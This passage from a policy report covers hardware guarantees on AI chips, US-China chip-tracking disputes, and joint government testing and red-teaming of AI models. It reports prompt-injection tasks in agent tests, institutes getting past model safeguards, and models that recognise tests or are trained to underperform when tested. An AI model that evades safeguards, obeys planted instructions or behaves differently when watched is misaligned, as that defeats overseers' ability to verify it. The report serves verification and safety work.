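In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device that could perform all these functions, which they call a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. A sealed, tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip, its memory and a *guarantee processor*, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read everything that enters or leaves the chip.

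Suppose an agreement limits training to 10²⁵ FLOP. The guarantee processors in a training run would count their chips' operations and combine the counts into a single signed claim that the run stayed below the limit. The verifier would not learn the exact total or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open an enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the keys so the chip could no longer sign claims. The circuit could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

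States could use flexHEGs only to verify claims, or also to enforce rules, for instance by blocking any large training run unless several governments had approved it. Another rule could keep a powerful model on approved devices with its safeguards switched on. But a guarantee processor could not detect whether a user searching software for weaknesses wants to repair them or exploit them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues call flexHEGs conceptual and recommend working on offline licences and fixed groups of chips at the same time. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early ones to compromise on security. Adapting the network card that connects a server to other servers could be a shortcut. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one type of flexHEG in less than two years and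 then fit it to existing chips.

### What is ready and what needs research

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related controls by readiness. The table shows those that matter most here.

| Readiness | Controls |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections of data centres, cloud providers' records, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by signal delay, reports from existing protected execution, link limits imposed by outside equipment |
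| Needs research and prototypes | FLOP counters in the chip, attestation that could withstand a state, flexHEGs, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Link limits built into the chip, training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

Ansari based the ratings on published research and didn't test any of the devices. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious view. The ratings are still discouraging for a treaty, because the controls that would be most useful between rivals are mostly in the lower half of the table. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers began at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

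### The H20 dispute and American tracking

China has already shown how it may react to American controls in chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claims that the technology for tracking and remote shut-off was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor.

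Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not and should not contain backdoors or kill switches, and that such features would also help hackers. A denial cannot prove that a chip has no hidden function. But China had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

American actions made the suspicion easier to believe. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. He also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. The devices were not part of the chips' circuits,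 but that might not reassure a Chinese buyer.

Foster co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025 that would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The US semiconductor industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

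The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reports that negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and let it choose signal timing, on-site audits or another method. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner with advance notice could move evidence beforehand. The Act would require a way to locate chips but not to switch them off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before going online.

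Nvidia has meanwhile introduced tracking without waiting for the law. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips. A year later it made the software compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with a certificate built into each chip and sends them to Nvidia's servers. Customers know about the software, so it isn't a backdoor, but it shows that Nvidia can impose location checks on foreign customers when Washington applies pressure, which is close to what the Chinese regulator feared.

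### Could rivals make the hardware trustworthy?

The attacks each side has to worry about depend on who designed the chip and where it is used. For an American chip in a Chinese data centre, China has to worry about a flaw hidden by the designer, while the United States has to worry about what Chinese engineers might do to the chip in a laboratory. For an American chip in an American data centre, China faces both risks, because the United States controls the chip's design and its surroundings. For a chip designed and used in China, the United States faces both.

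Ansari considers physical attacks a smaller danger than a backdoor inserted during design or production, because a backdoor could affect every chip in the series, while even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari therefore thinks verifiers should aim, as the IAEA does, for hardware that shows evidence of tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break.

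Publishing the chip's design would help guard against backdoors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests building on open projects such as OpenTitan, whose security chip designs anyone can inspect. But experts can miss a subtle weakness. The paper mentions long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

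If engineers from both sides developed the controls together, they would have to justify each choice to one another, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce. Aarne and Petrie think joint development may be necessary for the enclosure, because physical security is harder to prove mathematically than software security. Joint development would take longer than adapting an existing product, and the engineers might learn details of each other's security technology that their governments would prefer to keep secret.

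If rivals cannot work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If one side then used a backdoor in its own processor, the other's processor would expose it. Using two processors would perhaps raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the chip. It would also create a new risk, since either side could presumably shut down the other's chips by making its own processor produce a different output.

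Inspectors would still have to check that the finished devices match the design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of one in a thousand, including by taking detailed images of the circuits. At that rate, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is 63 per cent if 1,000 are compromised and 95 per cent if 3,000 are, but only 1 per cent if ten are. Sampling could therefore deter a state that needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but it offers little protection against the theft of a model, for which a single compromised device may be enough.

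The remaining option is to put the controls outside the chip, in network taps or a separate security device. Both sides could inspect these more easily than a processor with 80 billion transistors. This looks like the better choice for a US-China agreement over the next few years. Controls in the chip could add evidence, but neither government should rely on them alone.

### Export controls and mutual commitments

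An export control and a treaty could use the same circuit for different purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that deactivate or limit themselves when they enter an unauthorised area. This feature is meant to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, so it can be useful even if some get through. The exporting state holds the keys and decides which areas are unauthorised, and it doesn't need the buyer's trust.

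A treaty control has to cover both countries and convince both governments. The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, so it would give China no information about data centres in the United States, the ones it would most want to check. An American regulator that issued all the licences could also turn off Chinese chips during an unrelated dispute. A control that bound both sides would need keys divided so that neither government could change the rules or stop the other's chips alone.

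Petrie and colleagues nevertheless see export controls as a likely route to international use. Chip makers would develop the security features for export customers, fix the flaws and later open the design to foreign review. This would provide useful engineering experience, but it might not build trust. After the H20 dispute, China could reasonably see a device developed this way as an American tool, and the United States could find it hard to publish how the device works while still using it against smugglers.

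A treaty that uses the chips only for verification would be easier to accept than one that lets them enforce rules, because no government could shut off another's chips. Verification alone may also be enough to deter cheating. In a simple model by Aarne and Petrie, an agreement is stable if a cheater would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race before the others reacted. This threshold assumes that governments see at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in uncoordinated development, and value victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe count as zero, cheating at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for compliance. A government that valued victory much more highly would cheat unless the others could detect it sooner.

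## How have governments tested AI models together?

Governments have tested AI models together mainly by running the same public tests on models they could all obtain and comparing the results. An international network of government institutes has published three such exercises since 2024. The United States and the United Kingdom have also tested unreleased models with the help of the companies that built them. Joint testing has helped friendly governments agree on methods, and companies have fixed flaws quickly. However, no government is known to have used a joint test to check on an unwilling state.

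If an agreement bans certain abilities or requires certain safeguards, somebody has to test the model, because monitoring chips is not enough. Both sides also have to accept the result.

### The network and its members

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Membership was unchanged in July 2026, according to the British institute's report on the network's meeting in Seoul, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026).

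In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a return to long-term priorities, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the American institute had dropped earlier that year when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

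The United States has a political aim in the network. One of CAISI's goals there is to "counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs. An invitation to China therefore seems unlikely for now.

| Exercise | Models | Material | Languages | Who ran the tests |
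|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public tests of general ability | 14 in one test, English in the others | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025, safeguards | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 699 prompts | 10 | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| February 2025, hacking | Mistral Large | 40 tasks and 13,000 prompts | English, with Korean and Japanese versions | UK |
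| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks per language | 9 | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
| July 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks | English | UK, EU, Australia |

### One model, three scores

The first exercise was a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams wanted to learn how to run a test together. They knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

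On one benchmark of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team measured 96.4 per cent correct answers, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9, although Singapore had used the same eight examples as the United States. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced Singapore's lower score to differences in the limit on answer length and in the program that extracts the final number from the model's text. After the teams aligned these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than their stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5 explain, possibly because the British team used different worked examples.

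The second benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents something. The score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Britain measured 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The results differed because each country prompted the model differently, not because anyone had made a mistake this time. Britain gave the model basic instructions and no examples, Singapore gave it four examples, and the United States spent time working out detailed instructions that brought out its best performance.

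If an agreement restricted any model scoring above 80 on such a test, Llama would have been restricted based on the American result but not the other two. A rule about dangerous abilities should probably use the highest score, because a person who wants to misuse a model will also look for the instructions that work best. The basic instructions may be more realistic for a rule about how a product treats ordinary users.

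Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans supplied worked examples only in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, the network tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, which means trying to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran them on the models, and native speakers at the institutes judged whether each response was safe and relevant.

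They accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave an acceptable response only about half the time. On privacy, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for the other. A government that tested only in English could therefore miss weaknesses in other languages, and it couldn't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score.

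In the hacking part of the exercise, the British institute gave Mistral Large every task and prompt ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) contains no scores from this part, only lessons about method. The most practical lesson is that the teams saved a lot of time by agreeing on software and prompting in advance, which they had not done in the pilot.

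### Agents that can act

The network published its third exercise, the largest so far, in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver. It tested *agents*, AI systems that plan, use tools such as email or a web browser, and carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task for the part on fraud and data leaks. In some, the user asks for something harmful. In others, the request is harmless, but a file or website that the agent reads contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest are harmless requests that are easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one contains a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not affect real people.

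One model passed an average of 46 per cent of the tasks, and the other passed 23 per cent. The best result in any language was 57 per cent. These figures look much worse than those from the chatbot exercise five months earlier, but the two exercises used different models and tasks.

The pass rate also mixes safety with skill. An agent failed if it did something harmful, refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in a technical failure. Lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team found that planted instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, and attributed this to the models being too weak in Farsi to carry them out. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

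In the hacking part, the British, European and Australian teams tested two other models on two benchmarks, and teams from Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the transcripts. In one comparison, the stronger model solved about 68 per cent of the tasks in the easier benchmark and 11 per cent in the harder one. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting the teams varied.

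The network does not appear to have run a fourth exercise with all its members, but Singapore and Korea have continued as a pair. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three agents on 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks, in which none of the users had bad intentions. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely. The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main criteria, but each built its own test environment. In Singapore's version, for instance, the agent and a simulated user took turns, while in Korea's the agent had to decide when to ask the user something. Earlier teams had tried to remove such differences, but Baek and colleagues kept them to see whether the same problems would appear under different conditions.

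### Human and automated judges

People can't read every response in a large test, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them. In February 2025 the institutes compared one such automated judge with native speakers. They disagreed on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 per cent), Telugu (15.0) and Mandarin (10.6). The disagreements most often arose when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the automated judge accepted the response because of the warning.

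The gap was wider with agents. The institutes used two automated judges, which on average disagreed with humans about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin. Sometimes a judge misread the request itself, as when one classified an order to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

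Errors of this size could determine the outcome of a case. If an agent's true pass rate is 46 per cent and the better judge is wrong about 23 per cent of the tasks, always in the agent's favour, the agent appears to pass 69 per cent. This example is extreme, because some errors count against the agent and partly cancel out the others.

Human judgement also varies. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and annotators disagreed with each other about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Baek and colleagues tried to reduce ambiguity by splitting each task into 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions. For example, their judge had to decide whether an email contained an access key, rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". They still found gaps in how the judge interpreted the criteria.

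### Why the same test gives different results

The pilot showed that answer length, scoring software and instructions affect test results. The later exercises revealed several more factors, some hard to foresee.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls the randomness of a model's word choices. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 in the easier hacking benchmark, one model's average score fell by about 39 per cent, while the other's hardly changed. The second model had additional settings that excluded unlikely words, which may have limited the effect. (The summary in Seah and colleagues' report names the wrong model as the sensitive one, apparently by mistake, and UK AISI's web page repeats this.) Other changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop produced almost no additional successes, and running ten attempts at each task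 instead of five did not make the results much more certain. A test protocol may need to fix only a few settings, but the teams found out which ones by testing them, and other models could be sensitive to different settings.

Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One hacking task gave the wrong name for a file the agent needed, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Another required a download that the test machine could not make, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The faults probably made both models look less capable than they were, although a better model might have found a way around many of them.

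Translation can change what a question tests. One prompt in the February exercise was meant to tempt the models to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so a helpful answer was legal. In tests of agents, the translators also had to deal with computer code. If they translated a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent searched for a name that the database did not contain.

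### Attacking models across borders

The network's exercises mostly used fixed lists of prompts. Joint red teaming, in which testers adapt their attacks, has happened mainly between the American and British institutes. In November 2024 they published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both had examined before its release, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the other. They also got past Claude's built-in safeguards on most attempts.

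In 2025 the two institutes worked with OpenAI to test products that were already in use or soon would be. OpenAI reported in September that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave the British testers unusual access, including the internal reasoning of the program that monitors conversations and versions of its models without the normal refusals. This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws that a company has missed. However, the testing depended on OpenAI wanting the flaws found, and the account of how quickly they were fixed comes from OpenAI itself.

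A public competition in the spring of 2025 covered far more models. The American security company Gray Swan organised it with the British institute, and both institutes helped judge it. Participants submitted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents from various developers. Only about 3 per cent of the attacks, or more than 60,000, made an agent break one of its rules, but every agent was vulnerable to some attacks, and an attacker can keep trying. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

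Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, organized a red-teaming challenge in late 2024 for participants from nine Asian countries, including China. Experts in language and culture tested four models for stereotypes in English and in their own languages, and found many in both. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, cites the challenge among its evidence that models have blind spots specific to particular cultures. The challenge is a rare case of people from China and from several of the network's member countries red-teaming the same models in one exercise, though the Chinese participants did not represent their government and stereotypes are a much less sensitive subject than weapons.

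### Could a joint result prove compliance?

For a result to count as evidence under an agreement, a second team would have to be able to reproduce it. The network accepts this in principle, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists transparency and repeatability among the points on which its members agree. The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), says that evaluators comparing models should always score responses in the same way, but may adapt the instructions to each model when testing the most it can do. It also recommends checking an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance leaves out red teaming and covers agents only in passing, although an agreement on dangerous AI would probably need these tests most.

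The tests would also have to be much larger. If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points in either direction. Reducing it to one point would take around 9,500 tasks. The margin covers only chance, not the effects of a bad translation or a lenient judge.

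Disagreements would be harder to settle between rivals. In the pilot, a difference of 6.5 points disappeared because three friendly teams met every week and shared their code and logs. If an American team measured a dangerous ability in a Chinese model and a Chinese team did not, China could blame the scoring program, and the pilot shows that it could be right. Both sides would need to agree on the scoring software, the settings and the procedure for disputes before anyone saw a result. The three pilot teams discussed a similar step, publicly recording the method before testing begins.

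Secrecy limits how far joint testing can go. According to UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute recommends publishing as much as possible about a test but withholding sensitive details, such as successful jailbreaks and questions about weapons. Outsiders can't fully repeat a test without its questions, so the results that matter most for security are the hardest to confirm.

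None of the network's exercises included a participant who wanted to deceive the others. In the first two, every model was open-weight, so each institute could obtain its own copy and did not have to trust a host to supply the right one. A state under suspicion might swap in a weaker model, or train the real one to perform badly when it detects a test. Models could plausibly detect a test, since some agents in the third exercise remarked that they were in a simulation. The network warned in February 2025 that nobody should read its results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

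The approach that Singapore and Korea took in 2026 may be the most useful of these for an agreement. If two teams build their tests separately and both find the same dangerous ability, the result is unlikely to come from a fault in one team's software. If neither finds it, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a single test could give, but both tests could still miss an ability that the model hides.

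## Could rival states red-team each other's models without giving away secrets?

Rival states could compare their test methods, and probably their results, without revealing much. Attacking each other's best models is harder to arrange, because a serious test for a dangerous ability involves two secrets, the owner's model and the tester's questions. Engineers have ideas for keeping both hidden during a test, but no rival states are known to have tried them.

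### Four levels of access

Suppose the Chinese government wants to know whether a new American model could help someone break into a power company's network. The United States could offer anything from a conversation to a copy of the model.

| Level of access | What the tester learns | What the owner exposes | What the owner could fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | How the other side looks for dangers | Its techniques and, indirectly, its worries | Whether it ever uses the methods |
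| Agreed test, run by each side at home | A score | The score | The model, the settings and the score |
| Remote interface | How the model answers the tester's own prompts | Its answers and weaknesses | Which model answers, and which hidden filters are on |
| Access to the weights | What the model can do after further training | The whole model, if the tester can copy it | Whether anyone really uses this version |

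In an exchange of methods, American officials would tell their Chinese counterparts how they test for hacking ability and what result they would find worrying, without revealing anything about this model.

Both governments could instead agree on a set of hacking tasks, run it on their own models and report the scores. The scores would reveal little about the models, but a dishonest government could test a weaker model or make up the results. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares such reports with an IAEA scheme in which states volunteer information beyond what they must declare. It suggests that AI developers could volunteer red-teaming results in a similar way, and rates the idea as moderately feasible because it depends on their willingness. The IAEA can also check what states tell it against inspections and open sources, whereas a foreign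 government would have much less to check a test score against.

With a remote interface, Chinese testers could write their own prompts and change them in response to the answers, so this is the first level that allows real red teaming. Both sides would give something away. The American company could read every prompt and learn what Chinese experts know about attacking networks. The testers could hide a weakness they found and use it later, or train their own model on the answers to acquire some of the American model's skill.

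Testers with the weights could train the model further to remove its refusals, then measure what it can do without them. If they ran the model on their own computers, its owner would not see their questions. But the owner could never be sure of getting every copy back.

American testers can download the weights of almost all Chinese models without asking anyone, but Chinese testers have no such access to the leading American models. Almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found unknown flaws in software, and said it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. By July the US government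 had restricted a later version, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

China has no access to the most capable American models, even through a remote interface. An exchange of access would also require the United States to give up more than China, which already gives away much of what it would offer. However, American testers can download only the models that Chinese developers choose to release, and a developer may keep a stronger model for itself.

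### Four risks of working with a rival

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues identify four risks a state could face by cooperating.

Joint research may advance AI capabilities in general, because some safety techniques also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers that people prefer. For a state that leads in AI, the bigger worry may be that its rival will gain more from the work than it does. Cooperation may also expose non-AI secrets. A joint study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, might require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A partner may also use its access to cause harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

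Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against these risks. The first is verification, which means confirming claims about an AI system or the resources behind it. The second is protocols, which are written procedures and standards, such as rules for reporting incidents. The third is infrastructure, which includes shared computers and software, and the fourth is evaluations, which include benchmarks and red teaming.

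| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

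Verification suits rival states because they can limit it to claims about things they both already know. An evaluation is meant to discover something new, which the model's owner can't always predict. Verification still has risks, because inspectors may learn about a site's security, and a partner could build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

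They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they don't advise against the other two. No risk is rated higher than moderate, which is encouraging for joint red teaming. The ratings are expert judgements, though, and each covers a whole area. Evaluations, for example, include both tests for biased answers and tests for help with nerve agents. The comparison also leaves out benefits, so an area could score well because cooperation there would achieve little.

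### Why weapons and hacking tests are harder to share than protocols

Two governments can agree on a testing protocol without sharing any test questions. The protocol can require a developer to test whether a model helps with biological weapons before releasing it, and specify who reviews the result and what happens if the model fails.

The test questions are sensitive because writing a good one about a weapon requires knowing which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like. A rival who obtained the full set would learn something about what the other state's weapons experts know, and could perhaps infer from the gaps what they don't.

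Good testers also know how to get the best performance out of a model, and those techniques work just as well for anyone who wants a more capable model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. The instruction is useful in evaluations, and developers have since built it into some products.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that developers could use an evaluation of a model's hacking ability to train that ability into a model. The scores would show them whether each change to the model had helped. This is a particular problem for hacking because a computer can automatically check whether an attempt succeeded. Biology tests are harder to use this way if the outcome depends on laboratory work.

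These concerns are weaker where both countries already have their own tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institution, evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of serious risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive people strategically. American developers have reported similar problems. Two countries that have separately reached similar conclusions can compare them without revealing their test questions.

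The drawback is that nobody could be sure the results were comparable. Even the three friendly institutes in the 2024 pilot got different scores for one model because they had prompted it differently, and rivals with different secret questions could easily disagree by more. To help with this, both sides could run a shared set of harmless tasks alongside their secret ones. If their scores on the shared tasks matched, they would have some reason to think their methods were comparable.

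Protocols can be political too. States and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that the same could happen with rules for AI. But a bad rule, unlike a leaked test, is reversible, because everyone who reads it can see its flaws and governments can renegotiate it.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A model's owner can choose which model to offer for testing, and a *cryptographic commitment* makes that choice binding. Before the test, the owner gives the tester a hash, or fingerprint, of the file containing the model's weights. Changing a single parameter would produce a different fingerprint. A typical fingerprint is 256 bits long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so no computer could find a second model with the same one. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights.

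Sending a fingerprint proves very little by itself, because the owner could send the right one and then run another model. A machine that both sides trust has to recompute the fingerprint from the file it loads for the test. Someone also has to check that the same model serves ordinary users. The audits designed for declared chips could check this by rerunning recorded requests on the committed model.

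A company may update its model every few weeks, and the fingerprint changes completely whether the update is trivial or makes the model far more dangerous. An agreement would need a rule about which updates require a new test. The rule could depend on the amount of further training, for example, but then the verifier would have to confirm that amount as well.

### Is the model complete?

Besides the weights, a product includes written instructions, filters, and tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Developers also decide how long the model may calculate before it answers. A model without these tools may fail hacking tasks that the finished product would solve. The owner should therefore commit to the whole product, including its settings, and the testers should also examine a version with the filters off, since a thief or a dishonest employee could remove them.

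A commitment covers only the models that the owner declares. Someone who tested all of Anthropic's public products in April 2026 would have missed Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos itself, but a government with a secret project would have no reason to announce it. Only chip monitoring or an informant could reveal an undeclared model.

### Does it behave the same when nobody is testing?

Testers can partly check this by *repeated sampling*. They send the same prompts many times through the official test interface and again through ordinary user accounts, then compare the answers. Suppose that the model refuses a certain request with probability p₁ in the test and p₂ in public. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of attempts they need on each side is roughly

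n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the model refuses 50 per cent of the time in the test and 40 per cent of the time in public, testers need about 385 attempts on each version to detect the difference. If the public figure is 49 per cent, they need about 39,000 on each. A crude substitution therefore takes far fewer attempts to detect than a subtle one. The method also requires a public version of the model, and accounts that the owner doesn't recognise as belonging to testers.

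Testers can also use random sampling to put an upper limit on how often a model fails. As in the audits of declared chips, 299 random checks without a failure would give them 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Even at a rate that low, a popular service could give many harmful answers.

All these figures hold only if the model responds to a test as it would to any other request, but models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. More attempts would not fix this, because the same bias would affect all of them. Samples of real use would be better evidence, but they contain customers' private messages, which the model's owner would want read by machines rather than foreign officials.

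### Secure test sites

A secure test site would let the tester's questions and the owner's model meet without either side seeing the other's secret. It could use the same kind of trusted machines, or the same neutral data centre, as the audits of declared chips. A test might go like this:

1. The owner commits to the model and the tester commits to the questions, so neither can change them later.
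2. Both send their material to the site in encrypted form.
3. The machines check the fingerprints, run the questions through the model and score the answers.
4. They release the result that both sides agreed on in advance, then erase everything else.

Bucknall and colleagues report that early proofs of concept suggest a secure environment can keep test data private. A test between hostile intelligence services would be much harder, because the model's owner would be relying on the test site's security to protect an entire model.

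Test results also reveal information about the model. If the site reports whether the model passed each of 100 tasks, it releases up to 100 bits of information, while reporting only the number passed releases less than 7. The total is safer to share, but the developer couldn't use it to work out what to repair. It might also hide a serious problem, such as a model that failed 99 harmless tasks but passed the one dangerous task.

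Red teaming is hard to do in a sealed site. Human attackers read each answer before deciding what to try next, so the site would have to show them the model's answers. An automated attacker could work inside the site and report only whether it succeeded, but it would probably miss tricks a person would find. Scoring would also be difficult because automated judges are often wrong. Friendly governments have settled disagreements about scores by sharing code and reading the model's answers together, but a sealed site would prevent rivals from doing that.

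A sealed site therefore suits fixed tests whose answers a machine can check. For other tests, the two sides could let a small mixed team read a random sample of the answers under supervision. That would expose some secrets, but the model's owner could limit how many.

### When an agent leaves the test

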